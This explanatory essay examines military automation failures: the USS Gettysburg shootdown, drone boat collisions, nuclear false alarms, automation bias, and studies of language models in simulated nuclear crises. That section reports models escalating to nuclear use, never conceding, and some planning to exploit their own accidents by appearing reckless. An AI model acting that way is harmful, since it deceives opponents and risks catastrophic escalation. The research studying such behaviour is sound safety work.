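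The crew also had little practice with the rest of the carrier group. TWZ reports that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The crew had not helped plan the air strikes that the carrier launched on the evening of 21 December.

According to Air Force Times, the strikes that night began at around 5 p.m., and Link 16 was down from about 6 until just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the ships, a decision that surprised Gettysburg's captain. Observers on the cruiser later believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two more Super Hornets approached, the ship had them marked as "unknown".

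According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift that had just taken over in the ship's combat centre did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. This made the fault far more dangerous. Suppose missiles and friendly jets are equally common among the objects approaching a ship, and missiles never answer an IFF query. If friendly jets fail to answer 1 percent of the time, an object that gives no answer has a 99 percent chance of being a missile. If they fail to answer half the time, the chance is only 67 percent. Sailors who knew about the fault would have looked for other evidence, but those on duty interpreted the lack of an answer as if the equipment were working.

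Link 16 should have provided a second, separate identification, because friendly aircraft use it to report their own positions, but it had also been losing those reports. The crew might have caught an error in either system by checking it against the other, but both were unreliable that night and the crew believed both were working.

At 11:25 p.m. GMT, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the cruiser fired at the first jet. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The crew fired a second missile within about a minute of the first, and also targeted a third jet but did not fire. For almost five minutes after the first report, the officer running the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire. The coupling was tight in the first minute, but after that there was time to intervene and nobody did.

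The Navy's investigators considered the captain's decision wrong regardless of the equipment. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that watch crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

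Outsiders cannot check how strong that evidence was, because the Navy blacked out much of the published investigation. Information that existed somewhere in the carrier group may not have reached the captain in the minute he needed it. Even if the finding is entirely fair, it does not rule out the software as a cause. The Navy treated it as one and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group. A crew can cope with an unreliable IFF, a patchy data link, a new shift or a change of plan, but no one had considered what would happen if all four happened at once.

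A fault shared by many systems may cause accidents in only some of them. Other warships had the IFF problem, but Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down an American jet in this campaign, presumably because the other conditions were specific to that ship and that night. One fault can also prevent the harm another would have caused. In February 2024, according to Business Insider, a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

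### The drone boats

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy tested autonomous boats from two companies, Saronic and BlackSea, off the coast of California. One boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit the stalled one from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

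Reuters, whose report TRT World carried, obtained and verified videos of the collision. The evidence for its cause is much weaker. One anonymous person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a mix of human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment. Two other anonymous sources said the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety, and no public evidence shows that its software caused either accident.

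If the anonymous account is right, the outside software could have sent a speed command, lost its connection, and then sent a stop command that never arrived. The onboard system would have correctly kept obeying the speed command, the last one it received. Each company could have tested its own product and found nothing wrong. A few months earlier, the Navy office that buys these boats had announced a successful demonstration of software that controlled BlackSea's vessels. Reuters does not say whether a learned component played any part in the accidents.

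### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents "normal" when they follow from the structure of a technology, so that no amount of care can prevent them all. In Ding's summary, the argument rests on a conflict between what complexity and tight coupling require. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody expects, so the people closest to a problem need the freedom to deal with it. But if the system is also tightly coupled, small errors spread so quickly that someone at the centre must keep control. An organisation with such a system cannot fully meet both needs.

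Other researchers replied that some organisations, including the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines, handle such technology with very few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" study small failures, move authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires, and let experienced people make decisions whatever their rank.

Ding thinks both theories start too late, after the equipment is in service. Contractors traditionally write military software in a fixed order called the waterfall model: requirements, design, construction, testing, use. Operators mostly see the product near the end, when changes are expensive. According to Ding, this produces confusing displays and leaves some hazards undiscovered and others unfixed. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

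The cases can help decide between these theories, which differ on whether anyone could have known of the danger in advance and who could have acted on it. White's death fits Perrow's theory best, since the two radars together produced an error that neither would have produced alone. Ding accepts this and calls the situation relatively unpredictable. But an interaction can be unexpected simply because nobody tested the parts together. Armies often place batteries near each other, and a trial with two radars and one aircraft might have revealed the ghost tracks.

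The Tornado case supports Ding's argument. Testers had found the problem and pilots knew about it, but it remained in the software. Even a better crew could have done little with a minute to decide and no IFF reply from the aircraft.

The Vincennes shootdown also supports Ding's argument. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted its display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His superiors refused, so crews had to compare altitudes in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Hindsight may have shaped memories like this, but people interviewed before the shootdown for a government audit of Aegis testing had already described unrealistic tests in which crews could guess where and when a threat would appear.

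The theory of high-reliability organisations explains the most about the Gettysburg case. One shift did not tell the next about a broken system, people with useful information did not speak up, and the crew had barely trained with the aircraft it was protecting. The case is also awkward for the theory, because the ship belonged to a carrier group, the kind of organisation the theory's supporters had held up as a model. Ding suggests this may be because much of the research looked at peacetime flying, when safety was protected from competing goals, whereas the Truman's group was under attack.

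The Gettysburg case fits Ding's theory only in part. The Navy said its contractors corrected the faults rapidly once the work began, which suggests the repairs could have come sooner. But the crew's reports of failures were not reaching the Navy's own commanders, so even a contractor eager to hear from operators could not have learned from those reports.

Whether accidents are inevitable depends partly on whether the question is about one accident or many years of operations. The Navy called the Gettysburg shootdown preventable, and it was, since working equipment, a proper handover or one order to hold fire might have stopped it. That does not show that a navy can prevent every such accident. Suppose a carrier group faces 200 situations a year in which it could mistake a friend for an enemy, with a 1 in 500 chance of doing so each time. The chance of at least one mistake is 33 percent in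 a year and 86 percent in five years, even though an investigator could explain afterwards how each one could have been avoided. Perrow's conclusion is therefore most convincing for a whole fleet over many years. It explains these particular accidents less well, because people already knew about most of the faults involved.

### The Kabul airlift and the limits of the cases

Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when more than 120,000 people left by air. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with rule-based planning software from its own software unit, Kessel Run. The unit's programmers work in short cycles and regularly show users what they have made. The tool replaced a programme that Lockheed Martin had won in 2006, which had involved few users even ten years after the requirements were set.

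The airlift involved 2,627 flights, far more than the Kessel Run tool could handle, and the tool began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the programmers made several repairs. They tried each change on a separate copy of the system while liaison officers passed on what the users needed. Ding argues that such quick repairs would have been impossible if the users had first seen the software on the day of its release.

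The case supports Ding's claim that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but it is weaker evidence that such contact prevents accidents. The operation lasted only 17 days, and nobody knows how a waterfall product would have handled the same surge. As Ding acknowledges, a scheduling error might have sent an aircraft off without refuelling support, which is much less dangerous than firing at the wrong target. He also doubts that continuous changes are suitable for nuclear command and control.

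Ding chose four American cases, partly because he had access to the people and records involved. The three accidents were also well-known examples for the rival theories, which makes them a fair test of whether his account adds anything. These cases cannot show how much the waterfall model raises the risk, because most American military software of the period was built using it. If nine in ten systems were, three accidents picked at random would all involve waterfall software 73 percent of the time (0.9³), even if the model had no effect on safety. To measure the effect, researchers would need accident rates for many systems built with and without the model, including systems that never had an accident. They would also need cases from other countries, whose armed forces buy software differently.

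## False warnings and escalation

In 2003, errors led Patriot batteries to fire on friendly jets, killing three people. An equally small error in a missile-warning system could start a nuclear war in four steps. First, a computer reports an attack that isn't happening. Commanders then have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Meanwhile, they protect their forces, for example by sending bomber crews to their aircraft. Finally, the opponent notices these preparations, mistakes them for the start of an attack and prepares to strike.

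American forces went through the first three steps in November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet warning system raised a false alarm in September 1983. All three cases involved older automation and, as far as anyone knows, no machine learning. No public evidence shows that any of these alarms led the other side to prepare for war.

### Minutes to decide

A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine could have arrived sooner. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the armed forces planned to use this time. Satellites watched for the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars then looked for the missiles themselves. Because the two methods detect different things, a natural heat source that triggers a false warning from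 a satellite should not trigger one from a radar.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly with Canada, analysed the data in Colorado. It sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. When something looked like a launch, duty officers at these posts held a conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a second conference brought in more senior officers. A third conference would have included the president.

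Officers had to sort false signals from real ones every day. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count four conferences at the second level and none at the third.

American war plans added to the time pressure. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, planners wanted to destroy Soviet command centres, missile sites and air bases as soon as warning of an attack arrived. A president following such a plan would have had to act before an explosion confirmed the warning.

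### Test data in the live system

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the alarm to test data that somebody had accidentally fed into the live warning computers. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the data came from software that engineers were using to test the computers. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

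The false warning looked like a real attack because it came from a simulation of one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it appeared at all four main command centres, so officers could not dismiss it as a local fault. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's flying command post, though the president was not on board.

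The satellites, which provided the independent check, had still not confirmed any missiles after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliation, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports. Land-based missiles would have taken half an hour to arrive, which left time for the check. But one American system for detecting submarine launches gave only three to seven minutes of warning, so the same check could have used up nearly all the time available.

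Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed America's top leaders. In its reply, the United States called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". It is still unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected the alert as it happened or Soviet leaders only read about it in the newspapers. If the leaders only read about it, the alarm is little evidence of how they would have reacted to American preparations in progress.

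GAO reports that NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

### A faulty chip and a line check

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Next, the Pentagon's command centre received a separate warning of submarine-launched missiles.

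A chip worth 46 cents had failed in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

The chip failure was a hardware fault, but the design of the software turned it into a false attack warning. GAO attributes the false warning to a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. In the simplest kind of check, a computer adds up the digits of a message and attaches the total before sending it. The total for 000 is 0, so if the message arrives as 002 with a total of 0, the receiving computer can reject it. This only works if the total is calculated before the message reaches the faulty part. NORAD later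 added a stronger version of this check and changed the format of the line-check messages. It also gave its officers a display of what they were sending to the other posts, which they previously could not see.

Officers realised within minutes that the warning was false. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different numbers. The simulated attack in November 1979 had been coherent and had appeared at all four centres, so the lack of detections by satellites and radars was probably the only strong evidence that it was not real.

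On 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. According to a command history released by the National Security Archive, by the end of the month the Joint Chiefs of Staff had issued new procedures to prevent forces from being moved on the basis of computer-generated data alone.

Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date is probably right, because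 the hour fits and 2,200 is the kind of number a chip writing twos among zeros would produce, although 250 is not.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds registered on a satellite as rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. He later said he doubted that an American first strike would consist of only a few missiles.

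Petrov's job was to report warnings, and others would have had to order a launch. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore goes beyond the evidence in claiming that only his doubt stopped a retaliatory launch. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have been under great pressure, with very little time to find the mistake. No Soviet investigation as detailed as the American ones is public, so outsiders cannot tell how close his superiors might have come to launching.

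At the time of the alarm, Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking superiority, possibly in order to strike first, according to a declassified American report quoted by The World. Two months later, the Soviet Union put strategic nuclear forces on alert during a war scare. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) presents documents suggesting that Soviet behaviour combined bluster with real fear.

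### Whether safeguards or luck prevented a war

Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised the computer's error and prevented any irrevocable step. Defense Secretary Harold Brown similarly told Carter that more false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would contain them. But in 1985 GAO told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

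The absence of war is not enough to settle this disagreement, because peace would have been likely whether each alarm had a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a war. The three cases include four alarms, counting 3 and 6 June separately, and the chance of getting through all four would be 66 percent (0.9⁴) at the higher risk and 99.6 percent at the lower.

The details of each alarm are better evidence, because they show that people could check the warning against separate sensors and that bombers with running engines were still many steps from an attack. They also show how much depended on the political situation, because most warnings of attack are false when attacks are rare, just as most of a target recogniser's alerts are false when targets are rare.

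Suppose the system never misses an attack and gives a false warning on one night in 200. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack on any night might be one in a million, a warning has a 0.02 percent chance of being real. During a grave crisis, when the chance of an attack on any night might be one in a hundred, the same warning has a 67 percent chance of being real.

If independent sensors would miss a real attack only once in 1,000 times, and they show nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 67 percent to 0.2 percent. This check works only if the officers have time to consult the sensors and the sensors don't share the warning system's fault.

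Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before a chip failure caused the 1980 alerts, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one seemed as if it might be heading for the United States.

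The false warning of June 1980 was contained mostly by safeguards, which gave officers several strong reasons to disbelieve their screens. Luck probably played a larger part in November 1979, because a convincing simulation happened to appear in peacetime and left enough time to wait for satellite data. In 1983, a tense year, the outcome depended heavily on one officer's judgement, though there is too little evidence to say how heavily.

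### Safeguards that create new failures

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to nuclear weapons. He argues that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless person rather than the design of the warning system and the organisations that ran it. He also challenges the belief that adding backups and checks always makes a system safer. Extra parts make the system more complicated, can hide each other's faults, and can encourage people to take more risks because they trust the backup.

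Safeguards can contribute to a false alarm, as two did in June 1980. NORAD sent messages to check its lines so that it wouldn't lose contact during an attack, and these messages carried the false missile counts. The Pentagon's duty officer then called the second-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference triggered its own precautions, so a flying command post in the Pacific prepared for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

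False warnings are hard to avoid because reducing them can make a system more likely to miss a real attack. Suppose a warning sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing an attack and a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given test period. Engineers add a second, independent sensor with the same error rates.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of missing an attack | Chance of a false alarm |
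|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |

A backup sensor that protects against surprise thus nearly doubles false alarms, unless commanders wait for both sensors to agree. American forces could use different rules for different actions. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers after any indication of an attack, since starting engines is reversible. A nuclear strike required much stronger evidence and a decision by senior leaders. But an opponent may see the reversible steps and cannot be sure that American forces will stop there.

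In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if a surprise American strike killed its leaders. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles if contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear explosions were detected. But this also left fewer people to notice a mistake.

In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring and that the computers at NORAD and the other commands still did not process data identically. But Bruce Blair, a nuclear-command expert cited by the National Security Archive, wrote that the failures after 1980 had not triggered alert measures. People seem to have become better at containing the errors.

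### Escalation between automated forces

After the June alarms, journalists asked what would happen if Soviet duty officers saw the American alert on their own warning systems and responded. An unnamed defence official could not rule out a "chain reaction" and said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. People on both sides would at least have had a chance to question what was happening, which they might not have if each side had automated its response.

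In a simple model of escalation, each side answers the other's last move with one g times as forceful, so n responses multiply the original force by gⁿ. Ten responses shrink the force to about a tenth of its original size if g is 0.8, and make it 58 times as large if g is 1.5. The speed of the responses does not affect these figures, but ten responses take five hours at 30 minutes each and 50 seconds at five seconds each. Automation can therefore remove the time in which people might stop an exchange that would escalate at any speed.

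Armed forces have reasons to accept this risk. A system that waits for a person may lose to one that doesn't. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave leaders less room to back down. But no one has documented two automated forces escalating against each other, so the danger remains a hypothesis. When an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery in 2003, the incident was similar but much smaller, with a human pilot on one side and no further response.

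Stock markets offer a better-documented case of fast programs reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A joint report by the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described how one investor used an automated program to sell a very large number of futures contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

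An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled many trades made at prices far from normal. Both remedies depended on an authority that everyone in the market had to obey, and opposing forces in a battle have no such authority over them. A commander who pauses when the enemy does not may be hit while waiting, and losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed afterward.

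The analogy with automated trading has other limits. Trading programs routinely make thousands of transactions, while most governments want to avoid war and can set much higher thresholds for firing. Military systems also respond to fewer signals than trading programs do, and those signals are more ambiguous than prices. The crash shows that a feedback loop can develop faster than the people responsible for it can respond, but it provides almost no evidence about how often armed forces would create one.

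### Language models in nuclear war games

Researchers cannot observe automated forces in a real nuclear crisis, so several have tested language models in simulated ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models act for invented nations. Most escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases the games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated American–Chinese crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both experiments used models that are now far out of date.

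Payne ran 21 games between newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. In each of the 329 turns, the models predicted each other's moves, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

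At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

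No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all games with one. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

In Payne's simulation, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. Two of the three all-out wars began with such an accident. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, such as an expanded campaign of limited nuclear strikes, and the accident turned it into a full strategic attack. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

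Payne's games illustrate how an error can turn an already dangerous situation into a catastrophe, but the frequency of accidents depends on the settings Payne chose. The games had at least 268 nuclear-level actions, or about 13 per game. If each had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, between 49 and 88 percent of games should contain at least one, and 86 percent did. Accidents in the games could only make an action more severe.

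The scoring also favored escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Real leaders can also lose territory by backing down, but escalating puts their own cities at risk, which no score can fully represent.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in an invented board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. Each model faced three versions of the situation in four languages, 30 times each, for 3,240 decisions in all. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs under every condition. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English unless it was losing.

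The wording could matter as much as the choice of model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and did not need to strike, it launched a strike in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. Explicitly instructing it to reason in English raised the English figure to 93 percent, although the instruction added no information about the game.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, with varied countries and wording, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for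 GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of those GLM answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, but only 1.9 percent of the time.

The models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

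The best reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of a model is that the same model's rate differs greatly between studies. GPT-5.2 launched in almost every run of Touchent's game, but chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in no more than 23 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in at least 53 percent of Touchent's English runs, compared with 1.9 percent in the benchmark. The rules, the options and the wording account for much of the difference.

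None of the experiments tested a fielded system. Jensen and colleagues write that their format is not meant to reproduce how models are or should be used, and Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of those decisions. But a model could still influence a crisis by summarising a warning or drafting the options a leader sees. To measure that risk, researchers would have to give comparable groups of officers the same simulated crisis, some with a model's advice and some without, and compare their choices and how long they took to check the warning.

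## Human supervision as a safeguard

Human approval prevents an accident only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised that missile warnings were false before anyone launched a missile. The US Department of War says that commanders will make every decision with Agent Network, so it is relying on people in the same way.

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports on a congressional hearing in September 2026 about whether human approval is enough. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who makes the final decision may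 lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system. This was testimony and not a study, but the accident record supports her.

### What a supervisor needs

Suppose a program labels a building an ammunition store and proposes a strike on it. The officer who must approve or reject the strike needs information that the program did not use, such as drone footage from the day before. If she sees only the database entry behind the label, she can check whether the program copied the entry correctly, but not whether the entry is true. The sailors on USS Gettysburg had a similar problem, because they did not know that their identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing.

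She also needs time to watch the footage. Her display has to show the age of the evidence next to the label, because she is unlikely to see a date hidden three menus down. She needs practice with wrong proposals so that she can recognize them, and the authority to refuse a proposal without first proving the program wrong. If she can approve with one click but has to call a general to refuse, she will probably refuse only when she is certain.

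Meeting one of these conditions well does little to make up for failing another. An officer who has a whole day to review a proposal but relies on an outdated database can still approve the wrong building. If each of the five conditions held for 90 percent of proposals, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59 percent (0.9⁵).

### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Even a supervisor with good information may not use it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to miss problems the machine did not report or to follow wrong recommendations despite contradictory evidence.

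In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simple simulated flight, some with a computer that monitored the gauges for them and some without. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though they had gauges they knew were reliable.

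Students in a laboratory have less training than a missile crew and much less to lose, but in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found similar errors among professional pilots in a simulator. When the automation falsely reported an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down, even though other instruments showed it was running normally.

Attention also fades when nothing happens. Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the British armed forces, whose radar operators were missing contacts. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

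People are also worse at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

If people who review targets behave in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the software's errors as it improves. When 500 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer who misses 7 percent of the errors lets 35 through. If better software reduces the errors to 10 and the reviewer then misses 30 percent, 3 get through. This means fewer mistaken strikes, but a commander who assumes that the reviewer still catches 93 percent of errors will overestimate the protection that review provides.

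More training may not steadily improve people's judgment of when to trust AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer trust a targeting program too much, though the experiment tested members of the public, not officers.

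### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. If N is the number of proposals, w is the share that are wrong and c is the share of wrong ones that the review catches, then

wrong targets approved = N · w · (1 − c)

If a system proposes 50 wrong targets, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of them lets 5 through, and one who catches 30 percent lets 35 through. In both cases, a commander can truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

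| Review of 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 50 |
| One reviewer who catches 30% | 30% | 35 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 30%, independently | 51% | about 25 |
| Two reviewers who catch the same 30% | 30% | 35 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 60%, independently | 84% | 8 |
| One reviewer who catches 90% | 90% | 5 |

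A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the first adds no protection, and neither does a second program that uses the same faulty radar. Extra reviewers can even let more errors through. A careful reviewer working alone might catch 90 percent of wrong targets, but two reviewers who each relax because they expect the other to check might catch only 60 percent each. If their errors are independent, the two together would miss 8 of 50 wrong targets, compared with 5 for the careful reviewer alone.

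Reviewers' time also limits how many errors they catch. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, 1,000 proposals need 333 hours. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 80 hours, enough to check 240 proposals. If they choose those at random, catch 90 percent of the errors among them and approve the rest unchecked, about 39 wrong targets will remain. They would do much better by checking the riskiest proposals first. If the 240 targets closest to homes, clinics and schools included 40 of the 50 errors, only 14 wrong targets would remain.

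Reviewers also reject legitimate targets. If 50 of 1,000 proposed strikes are mistakes, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of the mistakes but rejects 10 percent of the correct proposals will block 45 mistakes and 95 legitimate strikes. Commanders will constantly press for less strict review because they see the delays to those 95 strikes at once and may never hear about the 45 accidents the reviewer prevented.

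### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. The crew mistook an approaching Iran Air flight for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. According to *Machine Failing*, the decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar screen.

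The official Fogarty report found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The airliner was climbing, and the ship's computer had its altitude right, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. They also pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread or ignore evidence that does not fit one.

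Later researchers gave more weight to the display, which showed altitude but not its rate of change. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, sailors had to compare two altitudes. This is simple with one aircraft on a quiet day, but during a fight with speedboats they could easily misremember the first number or take it from the wrong line.

No one has settled why the crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending. In Captain Dotterway's reconstruction, they looked up a track number that Aegis had already matched to another aircraft. She faulted the interface, and Ding argues that Aegis should at least have alerted its operators when it changed a track number. Another explanation is that someone read the distance column as altitude. The distance would have fallen steadily as the airliner approached, for instance from 20 miles to 18 to 16, which would have looked like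 a descent.

The track-number account explains more because it shows how several people could have made the same error. Several reports of a descent would have sounded to the captain like independent confirmation, but if everyone reporting had looked up the same wrong number, they were all repeating a single mistake. Neither account rules out scenario fulfilment, since a crew expecting an attack would be less likely to question a number that fit that expectation.

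The Fogarty report contains little about how the display was designed. It refers to the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. The crew also had weaknesses. A Newsweek investigation described a tactical officer who was uncomfortable with computers and, according to a colleague, used his screen to hold sticky notes.

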